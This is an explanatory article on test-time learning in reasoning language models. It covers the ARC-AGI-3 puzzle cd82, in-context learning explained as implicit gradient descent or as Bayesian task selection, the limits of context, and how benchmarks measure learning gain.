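# Test-time learning in reasoning language models: can they adapt to new problems without retraining?

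## What is test-time learning, and how does it differ from thinking longer?

Test-time learning is an AI system's improvement through experience it gains while in use. In machine learning, "test time" means the period after training ends. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *How Far Can LLMs Improve from Experience?*, describe test-time learning as a model's ability to "adapt and improve through its own test-time experience", whether the change is in the text the model reads or in its internal numbers. The language models behind current chatbots and software agents normally stop changing internally before the public uses them. Researchers disagree about how much such a system can still improve at an unfamiliar problem by working on it.

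### Weights, context and harness

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose strengths are numbers called weights. The weights start out random, and training on an enormous number of examples adjusts them slightly whenever the model makes a mistake. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides training into pre-training, in which the model takes in billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, and post-training, which includes rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones (reinforcement learning). The developer then freezes the model, and its weights no longer change. *Teaching AI to learn*, an early 2026 news article in Transformer, gives the example of a user telling a chatbot that it did a good job, which leaves the weights unchanged.

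The model reads and writes in tokens, chunks of text about the size of a short word. It computes each new token from its weights and its context, which is all the text available to it at that moment, including instructions, the user's messages and its own earlier output. The context window is the maximum length of that text, and several companies now offer windows of one to two million tokens. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out working steps, called a "chain of thought", before it answers.

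An agent is a model running in a loop. Software called the harness (often called "scaffolding") gives the model an observation, carries out the action specified in the model's output, and returns the result. The harness also controls which parts of the history stay in context, so the same model can have a much better memory in one harness than in another.

### A button and a rotating object

In the puzzle game cd82, an agent sees a container, some paint and a target picture, but gets no instructions, and the buttons have names like ACTION3. When the agent presses ACTION3, the container turns. To win, the agent has to point the container the right way and then dip it, so that the paint reproduces the target. The game is part of ARC-AGI-3, a collection of unfamiliar puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation built to test how well agents adapt to novelty.

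Before the first press, the agent could think for longer. Extra computation of this kind is called test-time compute, and it usually takes one of two forms: a longer chain of thought, or many separate attempts from which the system keeps one. Neither can reveal what ACTION3 does. Let $X$ be the hidden fact about the button, $Y$ the weights and the opening screen, and $Z$ whatever the model writes after thinking. Since the model computes $Z$ from $Y$ alone,

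$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y),$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity tells about another. This is the data-processing inequality, and Li and Shi (2026), in *Interaction Scaling*, use it to argue that longer reasoning and repeated sampling share a ceiling. Both draw on the same frozen weights and the same prompt. An observation from outside, such as the container turning, can carry information that neither of them held.

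Li and Shi note that the inequality limits information, not the quality of answers. Much useful work consists of drawing out what the available information already implies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a riddle about something that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answered "sugar cube"; a reasoning model considered a pencil, a candle and a coffee bean, compared them against the clues and correctly chose the bean. Everything it needed was in its weights and the prompt. Mathematical proof is the extreme case, since a theorem follows from its axioms without any new observation. But an agent cannot deduce the hidden workings of cd82 from what it has before it starts to play.

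Li and Shi measured the difference on 15 hard programming tasks, giving a frozen model, Claude Sonnet 4, the same token budget under each strategy. Sampling many programs and using the real tests to select the best one levelled off at 86.7%. When the model instead revised its program after seeing which test had failed and on what input, it reached 100% in all three repetitions. The gap amounts to only two tasks. The same tests supplied the feedback and determined the score, so the experiment measures how much the feedback helped on those tasks, but not whether anything would carry over to the next one.

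Once the agent has pressed the button, it has to remember what happened, which it may not do automatically. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders describe a harness that discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. It kept the list of past moves and brief notes, but not the plans and insights behind the moves, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. An agent might still have "ACTION3: container turned" on record but have lost whatever it had concluded from it. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters.

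A model can remember what an action did without learning the rule behind it. ARC Prize staff reviewed 160 replays of two 2026 models for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In the game cd82, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 had worked out by the fourth step that ACTION3 rotates the container, and by the sixth it had seen ACTION5 dip the container in paint. It never combined these into "turn the container to match the target, then dip", and it scored zero. The pattern ARC Prize found most often was a model correctly observing a local effect without working out how the game as a whole worked. This diagnosis is based on the models' written reasoning, which may leave out part of what a model computes. Coding agents compared that reasoning with a known winning strategy, and people then checked the results by hand. A rule is more useful than a record of past effects because it also covers positions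 the agent has not yet tried. A set of such rules that is good enough to predict what an action will do is called a world model.

Once the agent has two observations, thinking longer does help, because the remaining step is to infer the rule, and more computation may well do that. In practice, an agent in a new game needs both experience and enough computation to draw conclusions from it, which is one reason people confuse test-time compute with learning.

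Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, distinguish test-time learning from test-time scaling, their name for using more compute, by what persists afterwards. In test-time learning, information from use changes the system's state in a lasting or semi-lasting way, where state includes prompts and external memory as well as weights. In test-time scaling, the system searches, checks or calls tools, and typically keeps nothing once it has answered. *Do Not Waste Your Rollouts* (2026) describes why this makes ordinary search wasteful. A model making many attempts at one problem keeps re-deriving the same conclusions and running into the same dead ends, because the system discards each attempt. The paper proposes a shared bank of intermediate findings and known failures, so that later attempts can build on earlier ones.

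The distinction between scaling and test-time learning is not always clear. Niu and colleagues classify tool use as scaling, yet a model that reads a failing test and fixes its program has improved through experience, even if the improvement lasts only a few minutes. The rest of this discussion follows the broader usage, which counts that as test-time learning. This usage excludes a company training its next model on collected conversations, because the current system doesn't improve. Niu and colleagues attribute that improvement to training.

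### How long the improvement lasts

The shortest time scale is a single chain of reasoning. A model working on a mathematics problem may try small cases, notice a pattern and use it later in the same chain. Its "experience" is its own working, and by Niu and colleagues' test, most of this counts as just more compute.

The next scale covers the actions within one episode, which is a continuous attempt at a task from first sight to finish. An agent that turns the container on its third move and uses what it learned on its thirtieth is learning on this scale. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) calls adaptation during a task "intra-test-time" and learning between tasks "inter-test-time", and *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same terms.

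Learning across tasks is more demanding. An agent that has finished cd82 does this if the experience helps it solve another game in which orientation matters more quickly. Continual learning means doing this over a long sequence of tasks without losing what the agent learned earlier.

Repeated attempts at one task fall somewhere between the last two scales, and they make for a clean definition. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *EvoTest*, let an agent play the same text adventure several times in a row and reset the game to an identical starting state each time, so that any rise in score has to come from the agent. Write $s_e$ for everything about the agent that can change (its instructions, its stored notes, possibly its weights) and $\tau_e$ for the full record of episode $e$. Learning is then whatever rule $U$ produces the next version:

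$$s_{e+1} = U(s_e, \tau_e).$$

For an agent that does not learn, $s_{e+1} = s_e$. He and colleagues describe such an agent in a detective game. The agent types GO WEST, the game replies "You can't go that way", the agent types GO WEST again, and in the next episode it will probably do the same. Thinking longer before each command might break the loop once, but the agent would have to break it again every time.

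### Where experience can be kept

*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) writes a model's behaviour as $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c)$, the probability of each possible output given the weights $\theta$ and the context $c$. If the architecture is fixed, experience can affect later behaviour only by changing the weights or the context.

Context is the quick way for a model to learn. A line such as "ACTION3 rotates the container" takes effect on the next move, without training and without damaging the model's other abilities. But the context window is finite, so each stored experience leaves less room for others, and the model has to process the text again each time. In *Infinite-Parameter LLMs*, Hernández-Lobato (2026) describes the usual system as rereading supplied knowledge on every request and discarding it when the request ends.

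Files can preserve information that would otherwise be discarded. An agent can save its note about ACTION3 to disk, or a chatbot can store facts about a user in a database, and either can look the material up months later. A file affects behaviour only once the harness or the model loads it back into context, so files make memory last longer but don't add a third way to change behaviour. Someone or something also has to pick the right note at the right time.

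Knowledge stored in a model's weights takes up no context. But putting the rule there requires further training on the agent's experience, which is expensive, and Mirtaheri and colleagues point out that an update that helps with one task can hurt others. In the worst case, new training overwrites old knowledge wholesale, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In a 2026 position paper on how to evaluate systems that keep learning, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues describe learning in context and memory features as already widely used, and changing the weights after release as still under research.

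### The claim that the capability is missing

In December 2024, the journalist Timothy B. Lee wrote that language models "seem incapable of learning new concepts at inference time", meaning while they are in use after training (*LLMs are much worse than humans at learning from experience*, Lee 2024). He included o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, so his objection also applied to models that think longer. People, by contrast, stay in "training mode" all their lives. Lee's example was Steve Newman, a former Mathematical Olympiad contestant who had written down how he solved a 2024 Olympiad problem. Newman worked through cases, found a pattern, discovered that it failed, and slowly developed a feel for which ideas were worth pursuing. Lee thought Newman was acquiring new intuitions while using old strategies, and that language models could only use old strategies. He acknowledged that AlphaProof,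 Google DeepMind's system for proving theorems, had its own process for learning about a problem while working on it.

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts the Dwarkesh Podcast, reached a similar view in June 2025 after trying to use models for transcripts and clips. The fundamental problem, he wrote, is that they "don't get better over time the way a human would". In October 2025, He et al. wrote that most agents behave like "clever but clueless interns" who can follow instructions but can't change how they work based on experience.

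These complaints differ in scope. Lee's was about forming a new concept from examples in context, He and colleagues' was about doing better on the fifth attempt than on the first, and Patel's was about the improvement an employer expects over months. A model could have one of these abilities and still lack the others.

Lee has since made his position more specific. In his 2026 essay *I don't think we are close to "AI scientists"*, he calls a frozen model's capacity to learn new patterns "greatly reduced" and emphasizes implicit knowledge, the hunches and half-formed associations that people rely on but cannot put into words. He compares a note-keeping agent to the hero of the film *Memento*, who has no lasting memory and leaves himself written instructions. At the next handoff, such an agent loses anything it cannot state explicitly. It would keep the note about ACTION3 but might lose its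 feel for what kind of game cd82 is.

The disagreement is partly about what "learning" means. Transformer's article treats learning as updating weights, so by that definition a frozen model cannot learn, whatever experiments show about its scores. Under Wang and colleagues' broader definition, the claim that models lack test-time learning is a prediction about their behaviour, which experiments could show to be false.

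Results from 2026 challenge that prediction. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* described a model that condensed the rules of unfamiliar games into its own shorthand and kept these notes as it played. Its best scores were 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another.

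## How can a model whose weights are fixed learn anything new?

New text in the context can change a model's behaviour without changing its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it drew wide attention in 2020 with GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. *When Context Sticks* (2026) describes an outer loop, in which training adjusts the weights over a broad range of tasks, and an inner loop during use, in which the examples in the prompt change the model's internal representations but not its weights. Any learning in the inner loop therefore relies on abilities the model gained in the outer loop.

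### How earlier text reaches later output

Most language models are transformers, a type of neural network that turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and revises that vector in a series of layers. A layer usually has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, then a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token's vector separately.

Suppose the context of an agent playing cd82 includes the note "ACTION3 rotates the container", and the model is about to write its next move. Attention then works as follows:

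1. The model multiplies each token's vector by three weight matrices to get three new vectors, called the query, the key and the value. Roughly, a key encodes what kind of information a token carries, a value encodes the information itself, and the query at the current position encodes what kind of information is relevant there.
2. It multiplies the current query by every earlier key. A high score means a good match, for instance between "which button turns things?" and the note about ACTION3.
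3. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1.
4. The model averages the values using those shares and adds the result to the current token's vector.

In symbols, with query $q$, keys $k_i$, values $v_i$ and vectors of length $d$,

$$\text{output}=\sum_i \alpha_i v_i,\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{e^{\,q\cdot k_i/\sqrt d}}{\sum_j e^{\,q\cdot k_j/\sqrt d}}.$$

The three matrices never change during use. But the shares and the values depend on the text, so a different note would send different information to the same position. The model stores the keys and values it has computed in a key-value cache. *ReasonCACHE* (Gupta, Isola and colleagues, 2026) calls this cache the model's "working memory".

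The simplest way a model can use attention is to copy. Each layer runs several attention computations, called heads, in parallel. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues identified "induction heads", which continue repeated patterns. If B followed A earlier in the text, these heads make B more likely after the next A. Copying explains a good deal, but not how a model can give a correct answer that appears nowhere in the context.

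### Gradient descent inside attention

Take a prompt with two pairs of numbers, (1, 3) and (2, 6), followed by the input 4. The ordinary way to learn from the pairs would be to fit a rule $y = wx$ by gradient descent, the method that also trains neural networks. It measures the error, finds the direction in which changing $w$ would reduce it, and takes a step that way. If the loss is half the summed squared error, then

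$$L(w)=\tfrac12\left[(w-3)^2+(2w-6)^2\right],\qquad L'(w)=(w-3)\cdot 1+(2w-6)\cdot 2 .$$

At a starting weight of 0, the slope is $-15$. With a step size of 0.2, one step gives $w = 0 + 0.2\times 15 = 3$, so the prediction is $3\times 4=12$.

Linear attention, a simplified form that leaves out the softmax, gets the same answer without ever fitting a rule. Let the inputs 1 and 2 be the keys, the outputs 3 and 6 the values, and 4 the query, and scale the result by 0.2:

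$$0.2\times(3\times1\times4+6\times2\times4)=0.2\times 60=12.$$

Both calculations multiply the same numbers in a different order. Gradient descent adds up value times key to get a weight and then multiplies that weight by 4, while attention multiplies by 4 before adding.

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proved that this works in general: one can choose the weights of a single linear-attention layer so that its output equals one gradient step on the examples in the prompt. (They average the loss over the examples, so the same step here would need a step size of 0.4.)

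The equivalence requires several simplifications. The attention layer must omit the softmax, which would make it return a weighted average of the values. No average of 3 and 6 is 12, and with the same keys, values and query, softmax attention would give about 5.95. Each token must also hold both an input and its output, which are separate tokens in ordinary text. Either the starting weight must be close to zero or the layer must leave the query token out of its keys and values. The task must be linear regression without noise. One step is enough in this example only because 0.2 happens to be the ideal step size; with 0.1, the weight would reach 1.5 and the prediction would be 6. A trained model's step size is a compromise across all its training tasks.

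Von Oswald and colleagues tested whether training would produce a layer that performs a step of gradient descent. They trained a linear-attention layer on random regression problems, each with ten examples, and never repeated a problem. On 10,000 new problems, its predictions almost matched those of one well-tuned gradient step. When they made the inputs larger than any in training, both methods got worse in the same way, which suggests that the layer was using the same rule as gradient descent. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) later gave a theoretical reason by showing that a single gradient step is the best available method for one layer of linear attention.

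Models with several layers outperformed the same number of plain gradient steps and matched a faster variant that also transforms the inputs between steps. When inputs and outputs came as separate tokens, a two-layer model used its first layer to copy each output next to its input and its second to take a gradient step. With softmax restored, the models matched gradient descent less closely. None of these experiments involved language, and von Oswald and colleagues expected their result to explain only "a limited part of a complex process".

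### The context as a patch on the weights

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, found a related equivalence that holds for ordinary softmax attention and for any prompt. They looked at the MLP, which receives whatever attention produces. Let $W$ be the MLP's first weight matrix, $a$ the attention output for the current token without the context, and $a+\delta$ the output with it. The MLP then computes $W(a+\delta)$. It would compute exactly the same thing without the context if its weights were $W+\Delta W$, where

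$$\Delta W=\frac{(W\delta)\,a^{\top}}{\lVert a\rVert^{2}} .$$

With single numbers in place of matrices, if $W=2$, $a=1$ and $\delta=0.5$, then $\Delta W=1$, because $(2+1)\times1=2\times1.5$. The patch $\Delta W$ is a rank-1 matrix (one column multiplied by one row), and it is the smallest change to $W$ that has the right effect. In a ten-layer transformer trained on regression, Dherin and colleagues compared the original model reading the context with a patched model that did not see it. The two agreed to about one part in a million.

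The identity doesn't show that the model retrains itself as it reads. The hardware never computes the patch, and the identity also holds for a network with random weights, which has learned nothing and can't use any example, so the identity by itself can't be evidence of learning. Dherin and colleagues also show that the patch's token-by-token growth can be written as gradient descent, but they point out that this is true of any series of additions if one chooses the loss to fit.

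Their comparison with real training is better evidence. They gave a pretrained transformer regression examples in its context, and separately fine-tuned its MLP weights on the same examples. The error fell in similar ways, and the implicit and explicit updates pointed in similar directions. This suggests that the gradient-descent account may extend to softmax attention, though the evidence is still only for regression.

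The patch also depends on the query, so the same context amounts to a different weight change for each question. In general, then, no single fixed update can replace a context exactly. Dherin and colleagues approximated a context's effect in a one-layer model by fitting a single patch to a set of sample queries, and the patch's error on new queries shrank as they increased the set to 100.

### Layers that keep a running state

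Some newer architectures store something very like a weight as they process text. Linear attention can replace the pairs from the worked example with a scaled running total of value times key, $0.2\times(3\times1+6\times2)=3$, and multiply that total by each new query. The memory then stays the same size however long the text is.

Simple addition has a flaw: if the two pairs appear twice, the total becomes 6 and the prediction for 4 becomes 24. The delta rule fixes this by adding only the part that the state gets wrong:

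$$W_t=W_{t-1}+\eta\,(v_t-W_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^{\top}.$$

With $\eta=0.2$, the state is 0.6 after the first pair and 2.52 after the second. Reading both pairs again takes it to about 2.92, and further readings bring it closer to 3. Each update is a gradient step on the error for the latest pair, so the layer performs gradient descent by design. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (Kim and Kothari, 2026) gives the example of a key that someone puts in a pantry and later moves to a bedroom. A useful memory has to replace the old location, and the delta rule does so by subtracting what the state currently returns before writing the new value.

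Kim and Kothari distinguish this "fast" state, which changes with every token, from the "slow" weights that training sets. Whether the state counts as context or as weights depends on the definition. In Mirtaheri and colleagues' notation it belongs to the context, since the model computes it from the text with $\theta$ fixed and resets it for each new sequence. But like a weight matrix, it also turns an input into a prediction. In the open Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8 models, three of every four blocks keep such a state. Saka (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?*, uses this to explain why additional gradient steps during reading improved these models' predictions by under 1%, compared with 5–8% for ordinary-attention models.

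A state of fixed size must lose information as the text grows. Kim and Kothari trained DeltaNet, a 1.3-billion-weight model built on the delta rule, to answer questions about facts it had read thousands of tokens earlier. The training raised its score on a reasoning test with inputs of about 8,000 tokens only from 4.8% to 9.6%. Ordinary attention avoids this problem by keeping every key and value, which takes more memory and computation.

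### Picking a task from a known set

A rival account of in-context learning needs no fitting at all. In Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, the examples only help the model work out which familiar task it is facing. Training documents tend to stick to one hidden theme, or "concept", and a model that can infer the concept predicts the next words better. Short biographies, for instance, often go from a name to a nationality. Given "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3 rated "Polish" as the most probable continuation of "Marie Curie was". Formally, the model averages over concepts according to how well each fits the prompt:

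$$p(\text{output}\mid\text{prompt})=\int p(\text{output}\mid\text{concept},\text{prompt})\;p(\text{concept}\mid\text{prompt})\;d(\text{concept}).$$

This account can also produce the 12. If training contained only two number tasks, tripling and adding two, equally often, then the pair (1, 3) fits both. The pair (2, 6) rules out adding two, which would have given 4. All the probability is now on tripling, so the answer is 12. We therefore can't tell from a correct answer which process produced it. The two accounts predict different results when the right rule was never in training. A gradient step can fit a multiplier of 3.7 as easily as one of 3, while a model that only selects among rules from training has no correct rule to select.

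Xie and colleagues tested in-context learning with an artificial language. They generated 1,000 documents, about 10 million tokens, from five concepts, trained small models on them, and gave the models prompts with up to 64 examples. A 16-layer transformer reached 84.7% accuracy on the smallest vocabulary. More examples didn't help a model trained on only one concept, and in-context learning failed when the prompts came from five concepts that were absent from training.

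The Bayesian account predicts that failure, but a model trained on five tasks may be a poor guide to one trained on much of the internet. Dherin and colleagues cite 2023 work by Raventós and colleagues suggesting that learning new tasks in context depends on how diverse the training data is. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, reached a general theoretical result that in-context learning is "more about identifying the task than about learning it". But their proof assumes that the training data is a mixture of hidden tasks and that the new task is one of them, which is already close to the conclusion. Azizian and Hasan (2025), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, found that training data with a long tail of unusual cases makes a model better at selecting the right task when conditions change, but worse at generalising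 from few examples.

There is also evidence that language models are not strictly Bayesian. *AutoElicit* (2024) reports a finding that they violate the martingale property. When the order of the examples carries no information, a Bayesian learner's current prediction should equal the average of the predictions it expects to make after seeing more data. If it expected its prediction to change in a known direction, it should make that change now. In Xie and colleagues' own experiments, reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10–40%, although their theory doesn't strictly assume that order is irrelevant.

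The Bayesian account specifies which answer the evidence supports, and the gradient-descent account describes a mechanism for reaching an answer, so both could be true. For example, a model could narrow down a set of known tasks by something close to gradient steps. Neither account settles the empirical question of how much large language models learn from the examples themselves.

### Recognising a task or learning it

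A few pairs of English and Spanish sentences are enough to make a model translate. But as *In-Context Language Learning* (2024) points out, the pairs don't fully specify how to translate. The model learned Spanish during training, and the examples only showed that the task was translation.

In 2022, Min and colleagues suggested that much of in-context learning is like this. They gave models examples with random labels, such as "The movie is great. The sentiment is negative". Performance barely dropped, so the models can't be learning much from correct labels.

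*Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes experiments that swapped the labels throughout a prompt, so that "positive" meant negative. Small models often ignored the swap and answered according to the labels' usual meanings. Dherin and colleagues, summarising the same line of work by Wei and colleagues, write that larger models do start to learn from switched labels.

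Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, set out to measure recognition and learning separately. They tested three families of models, with 350 million to 175 billion weights, on 16 classification datasets covering tasks such as sentiment and toxicity. They gave each model three versions of the examples. The first had correct labels. The second had random labels, so the model could recognise the task but not learn it from how inputs and labels were paired. The third had no task description and replaced the labels with arbitrary numbers, reassigned for every prompt, so the model had to learn what each number meant.

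With random labels, even the smallest GPT-3 model scored about 10 points above chance after eight examples, but neither more examples nor larger models improved the result much. With arbitrary numbers as labels, large models improved as they saw more examples, while small models did poorly regardless. After 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 model and the 66-billion-weight OPT model did as well with arbitrary numbers as with the correct labels. The gain was smaller on harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

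So Min and colleagues' finding applied largely to smaller models and few examples. Pan and colleagues acknowledge, however, that the recognition account could still be right. A model might map the arbitrary numbers back onto concepts it already has, using "0" as a temporary name for "negative". That would be "an advanced form of 'task recognition'", though the model would still have learned the temporary name from the prompt.

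In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) also found that models could learn truly novel tasks in context, and that predictions almost always depended on the labels. But the models had trouble fully overcoming preferences from training and didn't weigh all the information in the context equally. An ordinary learning algorithm would not keep its initial preferences this way if given enough contrary data. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found that recognition and learning compete during training, and that stronger competition was associated with worse in-context learning.

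Those experiments used models that are now old. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) reports a test of 17 models in which copying an example and applying a rule give different answers. Each prompt defines word endings, for example: "small" adds *-il*, "big" adds *-or*, "one" adds *-um* and "many" adds *-nak*. It shows three of the four combinations on made-up words, including *zud-or-um* for "big one zud", and the model must then produce the word for "big many wug". Applying the definitions gives *wug-or-nak*, while copying the nearest example gives *wug-or-um*. Since each prompt has new words and endings, no model could have memorised the answer.

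Eight models clearly favored the rule, six clearly favored the copy, and three were in between. Size didn't explain the split, since the 12-billion-weight Pythia model copied and the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B applied the rule. Yang and colleagues then blocked the models' attention to particular words in the prompt when producing the answer. Blocking the nearest example's ending had the larger effect in models that copied, while blocking the word "many" in the question had the larger effect in models that used the rule. This is direct evidence that the models that used the rule computed the answer from the definitions through attention.

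They also followed one model, OLMo-2-7B, through its training. Somewhere between 336 and 630 billion tokens, its answers began to depend more on the question than on the nearest example. Its accuracy on a four-way choice didn't rise above chance until about 1.5 trillion tokens, and it couldn't write the missing word unaided until about 3.6 trillion. Suppressing the attention heads that favoured copying didn't produce the right answer in a smaller model, but training on documents that define endings and then ask about them did.

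These results make the strong version of the recognition account hard to defend. The endings had no meaning until the prompt gave them one, and the better models used them correctly in a combination they had never seen. These models had learned a general procedure for applying definitions in training, which some other models never acquired. This suggests that it is better to ask how far a new rule can depart from the procedures learned in training than whether frozen models learn at all.

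De Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, applies formal learning theory to the dispute. One standard definition, "probably approximately correct" learning, requires a learner to reach low error with high probability once it has enough examples. De Wynter argues that in-context learning meets the mathematical definition of learning, but that only experiments can show its extent, because the model never explicitly encodes what it observes and relies on prior knowledge plus the examples in the prompt. The experiments tested four models on nine families of formal tasks, such as deciding whether a string of symbols obeys a grammar. They used several prompting styles and 0 to 100 examples per prompt, producing 1.89 million predictions per model. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of examples, and the models' results converged. Learning should produce these results, and pure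 recognition does not easily explain them, because it gained almost nothing from more examples in Pan and colleagues' tests.

### Reasoning text as working memory

A reasoning model adds its own text to the context it was given. Each token it writes gets a key and a value that the model can use when it processes later tokens.

This matters because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can carry out in a row before it has to produce a token. In the worked example with a step size of 0.1, one step gives a weight of 1.5, a second gives 2.25 and a third gives 2.625. A model with room for only one step per pass would have to stop at 1.5 and answer 6. If it writes "1.5" down, the next pass can start from there. Dherin and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Huang, Wang and Lee on transformers that learn to carry out several gradient steps through a chain of thought.

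A reasoning model would more likely write that 3 is three times 1, that 6 is three times 2, and that the answer is therefore 12. The rule "multiply by three" is then in the context as text, so the model can use it when generating later tokens without extracting it from the pairs again. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting*, analyse written reasoning as splitting a task into smaller ones. In their theory, it helps when the prompt has well-chosen examples for each step and the smaller tasks are easier to learn than the whole. Splitting a problem into steps that are just as unfamiliar would help little.

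The same mechanism makes mistakes last longer, because a wrong intermediate result also becomes input. Attention has no separate channels for text from outside the model and text the model wrote. The model's writing also adds no information about the world, for the reason Li and Shi gave.

### What the context cannot hold

Learning through context takes more computation as experience accumulates. Gupta and colleagues note that the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the length of the text, and that models often use long contexts less reliably than their advertised limits suggest. When they tested an older model, LLaMA-2, on school mathematics, adding more worked examples to the prompt eventually lowered accuracy.

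They then filled the working memory differently. With the weights frozen, they used gradient descent to learn a short set of keys and values directly from a large collection of examples, and placed it ahead of the prompt. This beat the best prompt made of ordinary examples by 44.8 points and used 90% less computation. The size of the gap is probably a poor guide to current models, which have had far more training in reasoning. But the result shows that LLaMA-2's frozen weights could support much better reasoning than text examples had brought out. Text can only produce the keys and values that the frozen matrices derive from it, and some useful ones may not correspond to any text. This gives some support to Lee's point about hunches that nobody can put into words. The method falls between prompting and retraining, though, because it needs a training run before it can help.

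The other limit is that none of this learning lasts. When a conversation ends and the software clears the context, it also discards the key-value cache and the running state of any linear-attention layer. Unless the harness loads saved notes, the next conversation starts with only the same weights. A model that has just worked out the rule from (1, 3) and (2, 6) will have no reason to answer 12 if someone opens a new chat and types only "4".

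## How can learning be told apart from ability the model already had?

An agent that finishes the game cd82 in a few moves may have worked out the rules as it played, or it may have seen that game or similar ones in training. Its score would look the same either way. Improvement during a test is also ambiguous, because a system may do better on its tenth task than on its first just because the tenth was easier. And a strong model may do well from the start without needing any experience, so its high score doesn't show whether it can learn from experience.

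### Skill and what it cost

In his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet argued that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce that skill by building in knowledge or supplying enough training data. He defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how well a system turns what it already knows and what it experiences into skill at tasks it was not prepared for.

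His formalism measures information by the length of the shortest program that produces something. For each task, it compares three quantities with the length of the full solution:

- Prior knowledge, $P$, is the share of the solution that the system contains before it starts.
- Experience, $E$, is the relevant new information that the system receives while learning.
- Generalisation difficulty, $G$, is the share of the solution that is still missing from the shortest program that handles only the training examples.

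Leaving out the weights for how much each task and skill level matters, and the averaging over possible training sequences, the definition is roughly

$$\text{intelligence}\approx\text{average over tasks of }\frac{G}{P+E}.$$

Suppose two agents become equally good at a game with $G=0.8$. One starts with prior knowledge $P=0.1$ and needs experience $E=0.3$, so it scores $0.8/0.4=2$. The other starts with $P=0.7$ and needs only $E=0.1$, so it scores $0.8/0.8=1$. The second agent needed a third as much experience, but it counts as less intelligent because it started with most of the solution.

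Nobody can calculate these numbers for a real system, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for a task, and few outsiders can inspect the trillions of tokens that give a language model its prior knowledge. Practical tests are therefore designed to hold prior knowledge constant, or to measure its effect and subtract it. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary on *On the Measure of Intelligence* written as a dialogue, questions whether intelligence reduces entirely to skill-acquisition efficiency. It accepts that such efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence, which is all that a test of learning needs to assume.

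### Subtracting what the system could do anyway

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, take the subtraction route. They run the same system twice on the same tasks. In the stateful run it keeps its memory of earlier tasks, and in the stateless run it starts each task afresh. The gain is the difference in reward:

$$g=r^{\text{stateful}}-r^{\text{stateless}}.$$

One task is a series of 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The agent may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and a correct answer earns the fraction of those queries left unused. The eighth question asks how many verified purchases there are in Electronics. An agent that remembers which table holds the Electronics reviews, and that the column "vrf" marks verified purchases, needs one query and earns 14/15, or about 0.93. An agent that has to rediscover those facts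 might need three queries and earn 0.8. The gain from remembering would then be 0.13. Both agents answer the same question, so the gain can't come from a difference in question difficulty, as it could if we compared question 8 with question 1.

To compare tasks with different reward scales, Asawa and colleagues divide the average gain by the room the system had for improvement:

$$\hat g=\frac{r^{\text{stateful}}-r^{\text{stateless}}}{r_{\max}-r^{\text{stateless}}}.$$

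They cite a precedent in education research, the physicist Richard Hake's 1998 survey of mechanics test results from six thousand students. With a maximum reward of 1.0, some possible results are:

| Stateless reward | Stateful reward | Gain | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.2 | −1 |

The system that scores 0.8 both ways has learned nothing useful, although its score is higher than that of the system that went from 0.4 to 0.6. The last two rows show a problem with the division. Near the maximum, a small improvement or a little luck changes the result a lot. Falling from 0.8 to 0.6 also lowers the result three times as much as rising from 0.4 to 0.6 raises it. At a stateless reward of 1.0, the formula is undefined.

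Gain is low for a model that already does well without experience. A system that scores 0.8 with or without experience has a gain of zero, which might mean that it cannot learn or that it had nothing left to learn from these tasks. An employer would probably still prefer it to a system that improves but scores lower. Asawa and colleagues therefore also report reward, measured against a fixed reference (GPT-5.4 with no memory of earlier tasks). The two measures can differ widely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had a normalised gain of 18.2% but a normalised reward of only 3.5%, because its own baseline without memory was low.

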